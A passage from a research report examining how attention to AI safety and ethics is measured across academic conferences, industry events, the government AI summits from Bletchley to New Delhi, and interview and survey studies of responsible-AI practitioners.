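| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |

Safety research grew extremely fast, mostly after 2023, and overtook ethics research in 2025. The number of ethics papers still almost quadrupled, and their share was higher at the end of the period than at the beginning.

Ethics did less well at the seven technical conferences, where it accounted for 4.2% of papers in 2025. Its share was roughly 3% in 2020–22 and 5% in 2023–24, calculated back from Silva and Oduro's rounded percentages. The share therefore seems to have risen and then partly fallen back in 2025, when safety overtook ethics. One year's decline is not enough to show that safety is pushing ethics out.

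These shares can't be used to continue the trend that Prates and colleagues measured, because a model that reads abstracts will find papers that a list of 28 title words misses. Fairness and discrimination make up 42% of Silva and Oduro's ethics papers, and neither word was on the earlier list. The new method's classifications are also uncertain. A second model agreed with the first on 98% of decisions about which papers to keep in the first pass, but on 85% of second-pass decisions about whether ethics or safety was central enough to keep a paper, which is only moderate agreement after accounting for chance.

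Definitions affect the counts even more. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used 216 keywords and then a language model to filter 102,329 papers from twelve conferences. They found 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics. Silva and Oduro's totals for 2020–25 are 2,182 for safety and 4,226 for ethics. The two teams covered different sets of conferences, but their totals differ mainly because Roytburg and Miller counted general work on robustness and explainability as safety, while Silva and Oduro counted only work on the alignment, misuse and control of highly capable systems. Among papers in both studies, Silva and Oduro agreed with 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels and only 27% of their safety labels.

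Even the narrow definition of safety includes much work with little direct connection to catastrophe. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming and alignment training account for 72% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, testing for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Labs' safety frameworks concentrate on several of these subjects, so citing the 6.4% as evidence of work on catastrophic risk would badly overstate how much there is. The count also excludes workshops, preprints and companies' own reports, where more of that work may appear.

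Silva and Oduro mainly wanted to know whether research on racism, particularly on harm to Black people, had grown along with safety research. The number of ethics papers focused on race rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, but their share of all ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this split is partly due to their definitions, which put most work on social bias in the ethics category. They therefore also checked the wording of all 254 papers focused on race. Only three described the racial harm in the language of safety, which the definitions can't explain.

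Changes in vocabulary complicate any comparison over many years. *Responsible for Whom?*, presented at a sociology conference in August 2026, compares wording in 85,480 preprints from 2018 to 2025. Words such as "safety", "risk" and "transparency" spread much faster than "race", "labor" and "power". If researchers now describe an old problem in new words, a count based on a fixed keyword list will show a decline in attention even if there was none.

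### Ethics conferences of their own

Ethics also has its own conferences now. The two largest, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society), began in 2018. Together they had published 1,775 papers by July 2025, according to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026). Silva and Oduro's figures show the relative size of that growth. The table also includes EAAMO, a smaller conference on equity and access.

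| Year | Papers at the three ethics conferences | Share of papers at all ten conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 138 | 2.0% |
| 2021 | 202 | 2.4% |
| 2022 | 300 | 3.5% |
| 2023 | 279 | 2.6% |
| 2024 | 330 | 2.3% |
| 2025 | 459 | 2.3% |

The ethics conferences more than tripled in size, but the technical conferences grew almost as fast. Relative to the whole field, the ethics conferences were largest in 2022.

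Although separate ethics conferences have grown, ethics papers don't seem to have moved to them from the technical conferences overall. The ethics conferences' share of all ethics papers fell from 40% in 2020–22 to 32% in 2023–25. If the papers had moved, a researcher who counted only NeurIPS would mistake the shift for a loss of interest in ethics.

Some subjects are much more concentrated in one type of conference than others, though. The three ethics conferences published 55% of the papers focused on race. At NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, almost half of the ethics papers are about privacy, while FAccT and AIES publish more on governance, participation and accountability. The technical conferences therefore publish more of the ethics research that can be turned into an algorithm. Ahmed and colleagues found a similar preference for technical subjects in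 companies' research on responsible AI.

Separate venues may also have separate audiences. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of the collaborations in their author network stayed within one camp, ethics or safety. *What's on the programme at #AIES2026?* (Smith, 2026) lists paper sessions for October 2026 on discrimination, work and education, law, health, auditing, and the vulnerability of people who use generative AI, but no session title mentions loss of control over AI systems. An engineer who attends only technical conferences could miss most of the ethics discussion, however large AIES becomes.

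### Industry events

Trade events matter more than research conferences to the complaint about markets, but their sessions are harder to count by topic because many have vague titles and no accompanying paper. A researcher would need several years of programmes from the same events to show that they have turned from ethics towards capabilities. The evidence below consists only of one event's programme for one year, an organiser's account of its own choices, and an attendee's impressions.

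*ODSC East 2026's Zeitgeist and Conference Report* (Ma, 2026) analysed a large conference for people who build data and AI systems, where Ma also taught a workshop. He downloaded 237 sessions and kept 193 after dropping those without abstracts and those that were receptions or badge collection. Four AI agents each read 50 abstracts and proposed a set of categories. Three more agents reviewed all the abstracts and proposals, and a final agent settled their disagreements.

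| Subject | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic systems (AI that plans and acts by itself) | 55 | 28% |
| Applied AI and introductory courses | 41 | 21% |
| Building and running language models | 37 | 19% |
| Strategy, governance and workforce | 32 | 17% |
| Data and infrastructure | 28 | 15% |

Ethics doesn't have its own category. The closest one, with 17% of the sessions, also includes corporate strategy and career advice, so its share is a poor measure of how much of the programme was devoted to ethics. The agentic category includes guardrails and ways to verify what an agent has done, so some sessions counted as capabilities are partly about safety. Measuring the share of sessions on ethics would require recoding the abstracts. Ma saved the data in a structured form, which would help with that and make a repeat in 2027 fairly easy.

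He drew his categories from the abstracts of a single year. This is a sensible way to discover what people were talking about, but it makes comparisons over time difficult because the same procedure might produce different categories the next year. A researcher interested in trends should fix the categories first and apply them to every year, with an "other" category for unexpected subjects.

Organisers sometimes explain how they choose topics. RAISE Summit's *How AI Conference Agendas Are Designed to Reflect Industry Shifts* (2026) is promotional, but it describes the incentives quite frankly. The Paris event expected 9,000 people in July 2026, 80% of them senior executives or founders, with most tickets costing between €599 and €3,499. The organisers say they use attendee data to decide which topics get priority and choose speakers partly for their "proven market impact". They measure success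 partly by sponsors' returns, judged by stand visits, new sales leads and how people see the sponsors' brands.

The organisers do include ethics in this scheme, in a category called "Friction" with regulation and problems of implementation. All three may look like obstacles to an executive who wants to install a product. But by the summit's own account, its emphasis moved from artificial general intelligence and infrastructure in 2025 to agentic systems and national control of AI in 2026. That history doesn't fit the complaint about a turn away from ethics, because both sets of subjects concern capabilities and markets.

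The closest evidence of a trend comes from business journals. In *The Evolution of AI in Business*, Bohr (2025) applied a topic model to 5,214 abstracts published between 2017 and 2023. Customer service and AI adoption took up a growing share, while the share for ethics declined. Critics of industry events describe the same pattern, but academics wrote these articles, and their topics may differ from what executives discuss on stage. The number of articles on AI in business also rose very quickly over the period, so the number about ethics may have increased even as their share fell.

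Risk dominated at least one AI gathering in 2026. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes The Curve, an October meeting in Berkeley of a few hundred researchers, lab executives, activists, politicians and journalists. Whether people can keep control of AI was one of its main subjects, and the mood was close to panic. Pariser warns that he saw only a small part of the event. The organiser is also a nonprofit that invites safety activists, so this much worry about AI is less surprising there than it would be at a trade fair. If a study used either The Curve or RAISE to represent "AI events", that choice would largely determine what it found.

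### Sponsors, and the distance between a stage and a lab

An event's agenda may be commercial because sponsors want it that way, because the audience does, or both. An organiser who needs sponsors' money has a reason to prefer sessions that bring in customers over sessions about harm. Executives who pay for a ticket to find suppliers will probably choose a talk on costs over one on surveillance, even at an event with no sponsors. To separate the two influences, a researcher could compare sessions that sponsors paid for with sessions that the same event chose from open submissions. If ethics is equally rare in both, sponsors' control over their own slots is unlikely to be the main reason.

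New technology can also change an agenda. Agentic systems were hardly a commercial product a few years ago, but engineering conferences would be expected to cover them now. Their arrival lowers the share of every older subject, including those the industry has no apparent reason to avoid. It is therefore worth checking whether ethics lost more of its share than a subject such as databases did.

Measuring what conferences discuss doesn't measure what a lab does. Most of a research conference's programme comes from people who work outside the lab. A researcher can count only papers and talks by the lab's staff, but the lab still chooses which staff to send to each event. It might send its safety team to The Curve and its sales team to RAISE, and each audience would get a different impression of its priorities.

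Talking about a risk is also much easier for a lab than delaying a model because of it. A company could sponsor an ethics panel the same week it cut its testing time, and ethics would still take up a larger share of the agenda. A lab whose engineers talk only about products may also have careful release procedures that wouldn't make an interesting talk.

Some of the most informative remarks at an event are not on the agenda. At The Curve, a friend who works at a major lab told Pariser that the labs all had plans for controlling and aligning their models over the next 14 months, but that nobody had a reasonable plan after that. This is one person's opinion, repeated second-hand, but it concerns what labs have prepared, which no one could learn from counting session titles.

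Events are more useful as a source of promises. When an executive announces that a lab will publish its test results or wait for an outside review, a researcher can save the recording, note the date and exact wording, and later score the promise like any other stated commitment.

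## Measuring what the government AI summits discuss

Since November 2023 governments have held four summits on AI, at Bletchley Park in England and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. They are the clearest example of a recurring event that brings together the heads of AI labs and heads of government, and the Seoul safety commitments came out of the second one. Critics often cite the series as proof that commerce has pushed safety aside. Researchers can check that claim by comparing the summits' names, which the hosts chose, the documents governments signed, the programmes, and the announcements companies and governments made.

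| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
| Signatories of the main text | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU | 61 countries and blocs | About 90 countries and organisations |

### Titles and crowds

The host picks each summit's title, so the change from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact" is only weak evidence for the critics' claim. Companies made the most specific safety promises of the series at Seoul, whose title had no theme. A researcher who relied on titles would wrongly conclude that safety had dropped off the agenda there.

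The summits also grew much larger. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* notes that Britain capped its summit at 100 people, while France invited more than 1,000, partly to attract investment. India opened its summit in Delhi to the public. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) puts attendance there at 300,000 and describes the event as more of a trade show than a policy conference. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives 600,000 recorded participants. An event that size covers more subjects than a closed meeting, so safety's share of the programme would probably have fallen even if governments had cared about it as much as before.

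### Counting words in the official texts

The fullest set of word counts is in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a page on a website about the work of Sunil Abraham. Abraham co-founded the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, and later became a public policy director at Meta in India. His table counts twelve groups of words in each summit's "outcome documents". It shows "safe" or "safety" falling from 82 uses at Bletchley to 38, 6 and 0 at the next three summits, and "risk" falling from 57 to 26, 1 and 0.

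These totals depend on how many documents each summit produced. The table below compares them with a new count of each summit's main declaration. The new count excludes titles, lists of signatories and words such as "safeguard".

| | "Safe" or "safety": Abraham's total | In the main declaration | Per 1,000 words | "Risk": Abraham's total | In the main declaration | Per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
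| Bletchley Park | 82 | 15 | 13 | 57 | 18 | 16 |
| Seoul | 38 | 12 | 18 | 26 | 4 | 6 |
| Paris | 6 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New Delhi | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), is about 1,135 words long and contains only 15 of the 82 uses of "safe" and "safety". The other 67 must come from other documents. The UK government published at least two more, *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) and *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement about a session with the heads of the labs.

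*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, 2024) contains the summit's three official texts. The leaders' declaration uses "safe" or "safety" 12 times and "risk" 4 times. Including the ministers' statement from the next day brings the counts to 37 and 26, almost exactly Abraham's figures, so he probably counted those two texts. The third text, an annex on safety science, would raise the counts to 52 and 27. The Paris and Delhi figures each match a single document. Abraham's table therefore seems to compare multiple British documents with one French statement and one Indian declaration.

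The choice of documents makes a big difference for "safety". Abraham's total falls by 93% between Bletchley and Paris, but the rate in the main declarations falls by a little over 40%. The rate even rises in Seoul, where his total halves. Much of that rise comes from a slogan. Five of the twelve uses are in the phrase "safety, innovation and inclusivity" or a close variant, which places safety beside two other goals and commits nobody to anything in particular. (One of the uses in the ministers' statement is in "social safety nets".)

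"Risk" gives a steadier result. Its rate falls by more than 90% between Bletchley and Paris, as does Abraham's total. The rate for Seoul still depends on which documents are counted. It is about 6 per thousand words in the leaders' declaration and about 11 if the ministers' statement is included. A researcher who read only the declaration would think governments had lost interest in risk six months after Bletchley, and would miss the ministers' more detailed passages on biological weapons and on models that evade human oversight.

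The Paris count uses the text in the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which officials circulated three days before the summit. The rate is that count divided by 799, the number of words in the final statement according to Deccan Herald's *Paris summit’s AI pinky promises aren’t enough*.

### Checking the zeros for Delhi

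The counts of zero for "safety" and "risk" in the Delhi declaration are correct. The text in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) also confirms Abraham's count of zero for "inclusion" and "inclusive". His count of zero for "open" should be one, because the declaration recommends "open-source AI applications", among other accessible approaches, "where appropriate". That single mention is weak support for the page's conclusion that Delhi explicitly embraced open AI resources.

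A word count can miss a subject that a document discusses in other words. India had organised the preparations into seven working groups, two of them called "Safe and Trusted AI" and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment". The corresponding headings in the declaration are "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment". The drafters seem to have replaced "Safe" and "Inclusion" while keeping the subjects. The most likely reason is that the United States government disliked the vocabulary of both safety and inclusion. It had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier, but it signed in Delhi. This is an inference from the wording and the signatures, since the drafters have not explained the change.

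The substitution weakened the text. At Bletchley, governments called "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" especially urgent. In Delhi they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The wording is similar enough that the Delhi sentence may derive from the Bletchley one, but it refers to "security aspects" instead of "risks" and calls understanding them important rather than especially urgent.

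Measuring the share of each text that deals with a subject avoids some of the problems with counting particular words. The Delhi passage on secure and trusted AI takes up about 11% of the declaration, and the Paris paragraph on trust and safety takes up about 9% of that statement. By this measure, Delhi gave the subject slightly more space than Paris did, although it seemed to have vanished when judged by word counts. Neither passage places many demands on labs. In Delhi, governments recognised "industry-led voluntary measures" and a voluntary library of testing tools called the Trusted AI Commons.

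The number of signatories varies between summits, which makes all these comparisons harder. Eleven leaders signed the Seoul declaration, while about 90 governments and organisations, including the United States, China and Russia, endorsed the one in Delhi. Some of the decline after 2024 probably reflects the difficulty of getting everyone to sign, since a text that so many rivals can accept will usually be vaguer. That cannot be the whole explanation, because China also signed at Bletchley, and the 28 parties to the Seoul ministers' statement agreed on quite specific language about severe risks.

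### What the drafters removed in Paris

Drafts are better evidence than word counts of whether promises bind anyone. Hersey (2025) reported in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* that an early draft of the Paris statement included the sentence "We committed to a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" about the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul. In the final text, governments wrote only that "we note the voluntary commitments launched there".

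Neither version of that clause contains "safety" or "risk" apart from the names of the earlier summits, so a keyword count would probably show no change. Yet this was the most important edit for anyone trying to measure the labs' conduct. The original sentence would have given governments some responsibility for checking whether companies had kept the Seoul commitments. After the edit, the checking fell to METR, the Midas Project and academics, who cannot require a company to answer.

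The edit came before the summit opened. Transformer's *Leaked* includes a full draft dated 30 January 2025 that already had the weaker wording. Speeches in Paris therefore cannot have caused the change, including the one in which the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. The French may have hoped to win the signature of the new American administration, which had taken office ten days before the draft. But the same draft was full of references to diversity, inclusivity and sustainability, which a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute told Transformer would make it a poor deal for that administration. Another possibility is that the organisers thought monitoring unimportant. Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

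In *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, Hersey (2025) found that successive drafts had lowered the ambitions on human rights, job protections and the environment, as well as weakening the safety promise. The United States and Britain still refused to sign. CEPA, a transatlantic policy research institute, says they feared slowing innovation and thought the statement did too little on security.

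In Seoul, the labs agreed to set thresholds for severe risk. Ministers also planned to work on such thresholds with companies and researchers, and aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Transformer found no discussion of thresholds in the draft statement, and the version from 7 February has none either. Governments therefore dropped the matter from their next joint text, though the Seoul wording was soft enough that this may not count as a broken promise.

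In Delhi, too, diplomats had agreed on most of the declaration before the summit. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) includes a revised draft, dated six days before the summit began, that is almost identical to the final text and already omitted the words "safety" and "risk". A declaration therefore mostly reflects what governments could agree on beforehand, and a researcher needs the programme to learn what people discussed at the summit.

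### What was on the programme

The early summit programmes were narrow. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) describes Bletchley as concentrating on the safety of the most advanced systems. Paris added tracks on subjects such as the future of work, innovation and culture. At Delhi, safe and trusted AI was formally the subject of one of seven working groups.

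Two people have counted the Delhi sessions and reached different totals. The newsletter NanoBits sorted 529 of them by subject. The largest groups were society and social good, with 124 sessions (23%), and governance and policy, with 92 (17%). The 29 keynotes and similar events drew far more attention, with more than 170,000 views in total, or about 5,900 each, so counting sessions gives too little weight to what the audience watched.

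Gupta (2026), in *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, looked at who organised 793 public events. Government bodies were involved in organising about 40% of them, and multinational companies and industry associations ran another 35%. He also did a keyword analysis, which he called rough. Words such as "innovation", "growth" and "scale" appeared throughout, while "human rights", "accountability" and "discrimination" hardly appeared in the titles of the high-level plenaries. Gupta founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, and is a critic of the government, but the organisers are on record, so others could repeat his count.

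Neither count can establish a trend, because nobody has coded the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris programmes the same way. A fair comparison would probably leave out Delhi's exhibition and hundreds of panels and cover only the sessions where ministers and company heads spoke, since all four summits had those.

Some of the safety discussion took place outside the main programme. The Safe and Trusted AI working group, which an Indian professor chaired with officials from Brazil and Japan, met in Chennai in December 2025 and held a public conclave there with AI safety experts, which a count of the sessions in Delhi would miss. During the summit week, Yoshua Bengio presented the second International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on risks from general-purpose AI, and other groups discussed how to test models that are too capable for existing benchmarks. Alanoca and Okolo observe that as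 the official summits narrow, side events such as AI Safety Connect have become more formal meeting places for people who work on ethics and safety. The main programme still matters more, because heads of government attend it.

### What companies and governments announced

At Bletchley, the heads of ten AI companies and units joined political leaders for a session on testing models for safety. According to Velasco and colleagues, companies were supposed to use the Paris summit to present the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul.

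According to the earlier count, most of the signatories published a framework around that time. But the companies published these documents themselves, and the governments' Paris statement did not address them beyond a clause noting the earlier commitments. Nobody at the summit had the official task of comparing the frameworks with what the companies had promised. The statement did not distinguish between labs that had published a careful framework and labs that had published nothing.

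The investment announcements got more attention. France announced commitments to invest more than €109 billion in AI over the next few years. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a $206 billion plan, a quarter of it public money. The Delhi summit followed the same pattern. In *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Nolan (2026) reported a $200 billion boost for India.

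These figures are promises too, and should be checked in the same way as promises about safety. Headline investment totals often mix new money with old plans, cover several years, and depend on decisions that investors have not yet made. They are also weak evidence that safety lost out, since a government can fund data centres and a safety institute at the same time. A better test would compare each host's spending on model testing with its spending on computing power, before and after its summit.

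Companies made new voluntary commitments in Delhi. The Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* describes one to test AI systems across more languages and cultures, with organisations and governments building shared datasets and benchmarks. This is more than a commercial pledge, because such tests could expose failures that tests in English miss. But the participants kept "flexibility" in their choice of tools and methods, and the commitment includes no promise to halt like the one made in Seoul, so a scorer would struggle to identify a company that had broken it.

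### Displaced, or joined by other concerns?

CEPA's Anda Bologa argues that growth has displaced safety over the series of summits. In her account, governments treated AI as a hazard to contain in 2023 and as an economic asset to win by 2026. Spending plans dominated the main stage in Paris, and the Delhi declaration set no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the summits as a conversation that began with existential risk and broadened to centre on AI's real-world impact. On this reading, Bletchley was the narrow event. A country with few chips, little training data in its own languages and no leading lab has good reason to worry about being left out. Brookings similarly says that much of the world fears economic and regulatory barriers will exclude it. Who benefits from a technology is as much an ethical question as who is harmed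 by it. The Delhi declaration covers affordable access, skills, scientific research and energy use, none of which is simply about profit.

The word counts are a partial test of whether the agenda only widened. If it did, words for other ethical concerns should have become more frequent as "safety" declined. The Paris summit roughly fits this pattern. Abraham counts "sustainable" and related words nine times there, more than at any other summit, and "inclusive" and related words seven times in a much shorter text than Bletchley's set of documents. Delhi fits poorly, because its declaration does not mention human rights, harm, equity or sustainability. Some of these concerns appear under other names, such as inclusion under "access", but nothing in the text corresponds to human rights or to compensation for people whom AI systems injure.

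Alanoca and Okolo make the same complaint from an ethics perspective. They argue that the organisers sidelined civil society in Delhi, and that the summit continued a shift away from governance and safety towards innovation and national champions. One panel that raised the problem took place in a distant room during the last session of the last day.

The Carnegie reading is right about benefits, since governments came to discuss a wider range of people who might gain from AI. Bologa's reading is right about harms, because governments also wrote less about preventing damage of any kind, whether from a biological weapon or from a biased welfare system. Saying that ethics replaced safety, or that growth replaced ethics, describes only part of this change.

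### Whose priorities these are

The host government sets each summit's agenda, so the agendas measure the labs' priorities only indirectly, if at all. Velasco and colleagues found that each summit's focus had largely followed the host's national priorities. Britain wanted to lead on safety, France wanted investment and India wanted to speak for developing countries. Each of the four summits had a different main host, so the agendas cannot show whether a change in focus reflects a worldwide change in views or only the change of host.

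Some labs wanted something different from what the summit hosts provided. Around the time of the Paris summit, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the risks of AI should be among the central features of the next one. The declaration that governments then produced in Delhi doesn't contain the word "risk", so anyone who used it as evidence of Anthropic's priorities would conclude the opposite of what the company has said publicly. OpenAI's position in Paris was closer to the mood of the event. Hersey reports its warning that Europe would not get investment in AI infrastructure until it made its rules friendlier to innovation. Because this statement came from someone at OpenAI, a researcher can compare it with the company's promises in a way that isn't possible with a communiqué.

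The summits show how much outside pressure the labs faced. In 2024, a company that ignored its safety commitments could expect governments to ask about them at the next meeting, but from 2025 it no longer could. The loss of that pressure may help explain why the number of published frameworks stopped growing after the Paris deadline, though the companies that had not published one may never have intended to.

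Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and CEPA lists the United Arab Emirates for 2028. Partnership on AI's *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* calls for developers, governments, civil society and affected communities to take part in the preparations, and Alanoca and Okolo want civil society to help design the agenda. Before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues proposed that three successive hosts plan together and that one track always cover the governance of advanced AI, whatever else the host wanted to add. Researchers could then compare that track from one summit to the next. Until then, they can settle their list of words and documents before the Geneva text comes out, save drafts as they leak, and check whether anyone restores the sentence about monitoring.

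## Asking and testing the people who do the work

Companies and governments publish their agreements, but outsiders rarely hear what a team said when deciding whether to delay a launch. Researchers learn about such discussions mostly by interviewing people who take part in them. A few have also run experiments, such as giving software developers a code of ethics and checking whether it changes what they say they would do.

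### Getting people to talk

Willing participants are hard to find. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Many others declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers. Researchers therefore often use snowball sampling, in which participants recommend others. People are more likely to trust an introduction from a colleague than an email from a stranger, but colleagues may share the same complaints.

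Participants also need protection. Ali and colleagues changed the names of people and companies, and four interviewees would not let them record the conversation. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, recorded only 11 of their 26 interviews and let several participants check the written notes. Anonymity encourages people to be candid, but it means readers can't compare what employees describe with what their employer promised. So these studies can explain how promises tend to fail, but not show that a particular lab broke one.

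To analyse the interviews, researchers attach short labels, called codes, to passages about the same thing, such as a launch deadline, and then group the codes into themes. Rakova and colleagues sorted their themes into practices that were common, just emerging, or only hoped for, which helps readers distinguish what people do from what they would like to do. Because the samples are small and not random, the number of people who mention a problem is a poor guide to how common it is in the industry.

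The earliest of the three main studies is *Owning Ethics*, for which Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and sizeable offices in California. They also drew on fieldwork, including meetings they attended. They call these workers "ethics owners", because in corporate jargon a project's owner is the person responsible for it. Ali and colleagues prefer "ethics entrepreneurs", because these workers have little formal power and must win support one colleague at a time.

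### What happens to a concern before a launch

Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that product teams were mostly friendly but ignored their advice when it threatened a launch date. One remembered teams saying, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Teams often asked for a review only after they had trained the model, when major changes would have meant missing the deadline. Reviews went better when they began at the design stage. An assessor with inside access could check whether reviews came too late by comparing their dates with when the team settled its design and launch plans.

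Most ethics staff could recommend a change but not require one. Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director at a large technology company who had never consulted its fairness team. He said ethical problems rarely came up, although critics had repeatedly said that algorithms from his part of the company were racially biased. The researchers then contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. The sample is tiny and informal, but an ethics team can't have much influence on product managers who don't know it exists.

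Some of the people doing this work did not have it in their job description. Of the 26 people whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 14 worked on their projects alone and 11 did so in their own time. The researchers also ran a workshop in which 13 small groups discussed how an imaginary AI company could improve. Several groups wanted individual employees, oversight committees and board members to be able to veto an AI system without being overruled. Such a veto could let one person stop a useful product for a bad reason, but the proposal reflects how little power these workers thought they had.

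Companies also judged success by figures that ethics work seldom improves. Product teams had targets for revenue, users or clicks, and promotions depended on meeting them. One of Ali's interviewees had interned at a company that made money by keeping users engaged. His job was to find proof that the harm from a feature would cost the company more than limiting it would, and he never saw strong enough evidence. The people Rakova and colleagues interviewed had similar trouble fitting their work into performance reviews. Some argued that fixing a problem before launch was cheaper than fixing it afterwards, which can persuade managers when the harm would become public. Others asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. Neither argument helps much when nobody is likely to trace the harm back to the company.

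Ethics workers adapt their words to the people they need to persuade. One told Ali and colleagues that she rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Counting those keywords in her messages would therefore understate her work on ethics.

Anyone who objects to a launch also takes a personal risk. A man who had started his company's AI ethics work said he left because he expected to end up as an unprotected whistleblower if something went wrong. Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work. Frequent reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, made things worse because ethics staff lost allies they had spent months winning over.

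Metcalf and colleagues found that ethics owners limited their own proposals to what they thought the market would allow. One executive said that a company following rules that didn't really exist would be at a disadvantage. Labs later made a similar argument when they added competitor clauses. Metcalf and colleagues also noticed that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch. Outsiders therefore hear little about objections that worked, and other companies can't learn from them.

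These accounts come mainly from people whose job was to raise concerns, and who may overestimate how often they were right. Some of the difficulty also came from how vague the promises were. When ethics staff showed engineers how to test a model for fairness, the engineers asked what score it had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them. A product manager who ignores a vague request under deadline pressure isn't necessarily putting profit before ethics.

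### The product managers' side

In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) put similar questions to product managers, interviewing 25 and surveying 303 people in product jobs about how they used generative AI responsibly. Ethics staff in the earlier studies had thought product managers had the power to decide. The product managers mostly saw themselves as applying standards set by senior leaders, and some assumed that another team had already checked for problems, so each group could believe that the decision belonged to someone else.

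In the survey, 77% of respondents said it was unclear what "responsibility" looked like in practice, while only 37% complained of a lack of incentives. However, people may not notice how much their incentives affect them. One interviewee said that promotions depended so heavily on shipping products that someone who stopped a launch could lose a promotion.

About 80% of respondents said they had taken at least one responsible-AI measure. Cheaper measures were generally more common. For example, 47% had taken steps to protect private data, but only 14% had done adversarial testing or red-teaming.

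Respondents at companies with a generative AI policy had 14.4 times the odds of having done adversarial testing. The paper's abstract describes effects of this size as "up to fourteen times more likely", but odds and probabilities are different. If 5% of respondents without a policy had done such testing, odds 14.4 times as high would mean about 43% of those with one had, which is less than nine times the share. The result is also only a correlation, and companies that already test their systems may be more likely to write a policy. The same person reported both the policy and the testing, and people who do this work probably know their company's rules better.

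Companies with principles also reported more of every measure in the survey. Mittelstadt, who co-wrote the survey paper, had argued in 2019 that principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI. Both can be true, because the survey also found more action where leaders were committed, and companies with committed leaders may well be more likely to write principles. The survey is weak evidence about AI labs in particular, since its respondents worked in everything from manufacturing to retail and many only used AI tools that others had built.

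### What had changed by 2026

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on change. It reviews 161 studies of people working in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, responsible-AI work was mostly improvised by a few enthusiasts. Since 2023, researchers have found more specialised jobs, more routine fairness testing and better records of how teams build and check their models. Some employees' performance targets now include the quality of those records, which addresses one of the complaints Rakova and colleagues heard.

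For one study in the review, Vaast interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they thought AI ethics had become a more important issue. Returning to the same people makes the study especially useful for measuring change, because it rules out the possibility that the second sample was simply more interested in ethics. However, it leaves out anyone who entered the field between the interviews.

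More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development, and the complaint appears in both the oldest and the newest studies. Responsible-AI teams are short of staff and have to fit their checks into product teams' schedules. The count doesn't show that three-quarters of companies neglect ethics, because researchers usually ask about obstacles, several studies may cover the same company, and only nine included participants from Asia. A company could also have greatly increased its spending on ethics since 2019 and still spend far more on new products.

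Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had previously published studies that qualified for the review. They know the field well, but they were partly reviewing their own work and their employer's industry. Their conclusions don't seem especially favourable to companies, since the authors call a lack of organisational support perhaps the most salient challenge.

Privacy ranked first in all four surveys that compared how much practitioners cared about different responsible-AI concerns. It also has some of the strongest laws behind it, and practitioners in many studies said they used the threat of regulation to get money and staff for their work. Start-ups found it harder than large companies did to spare money or staff.

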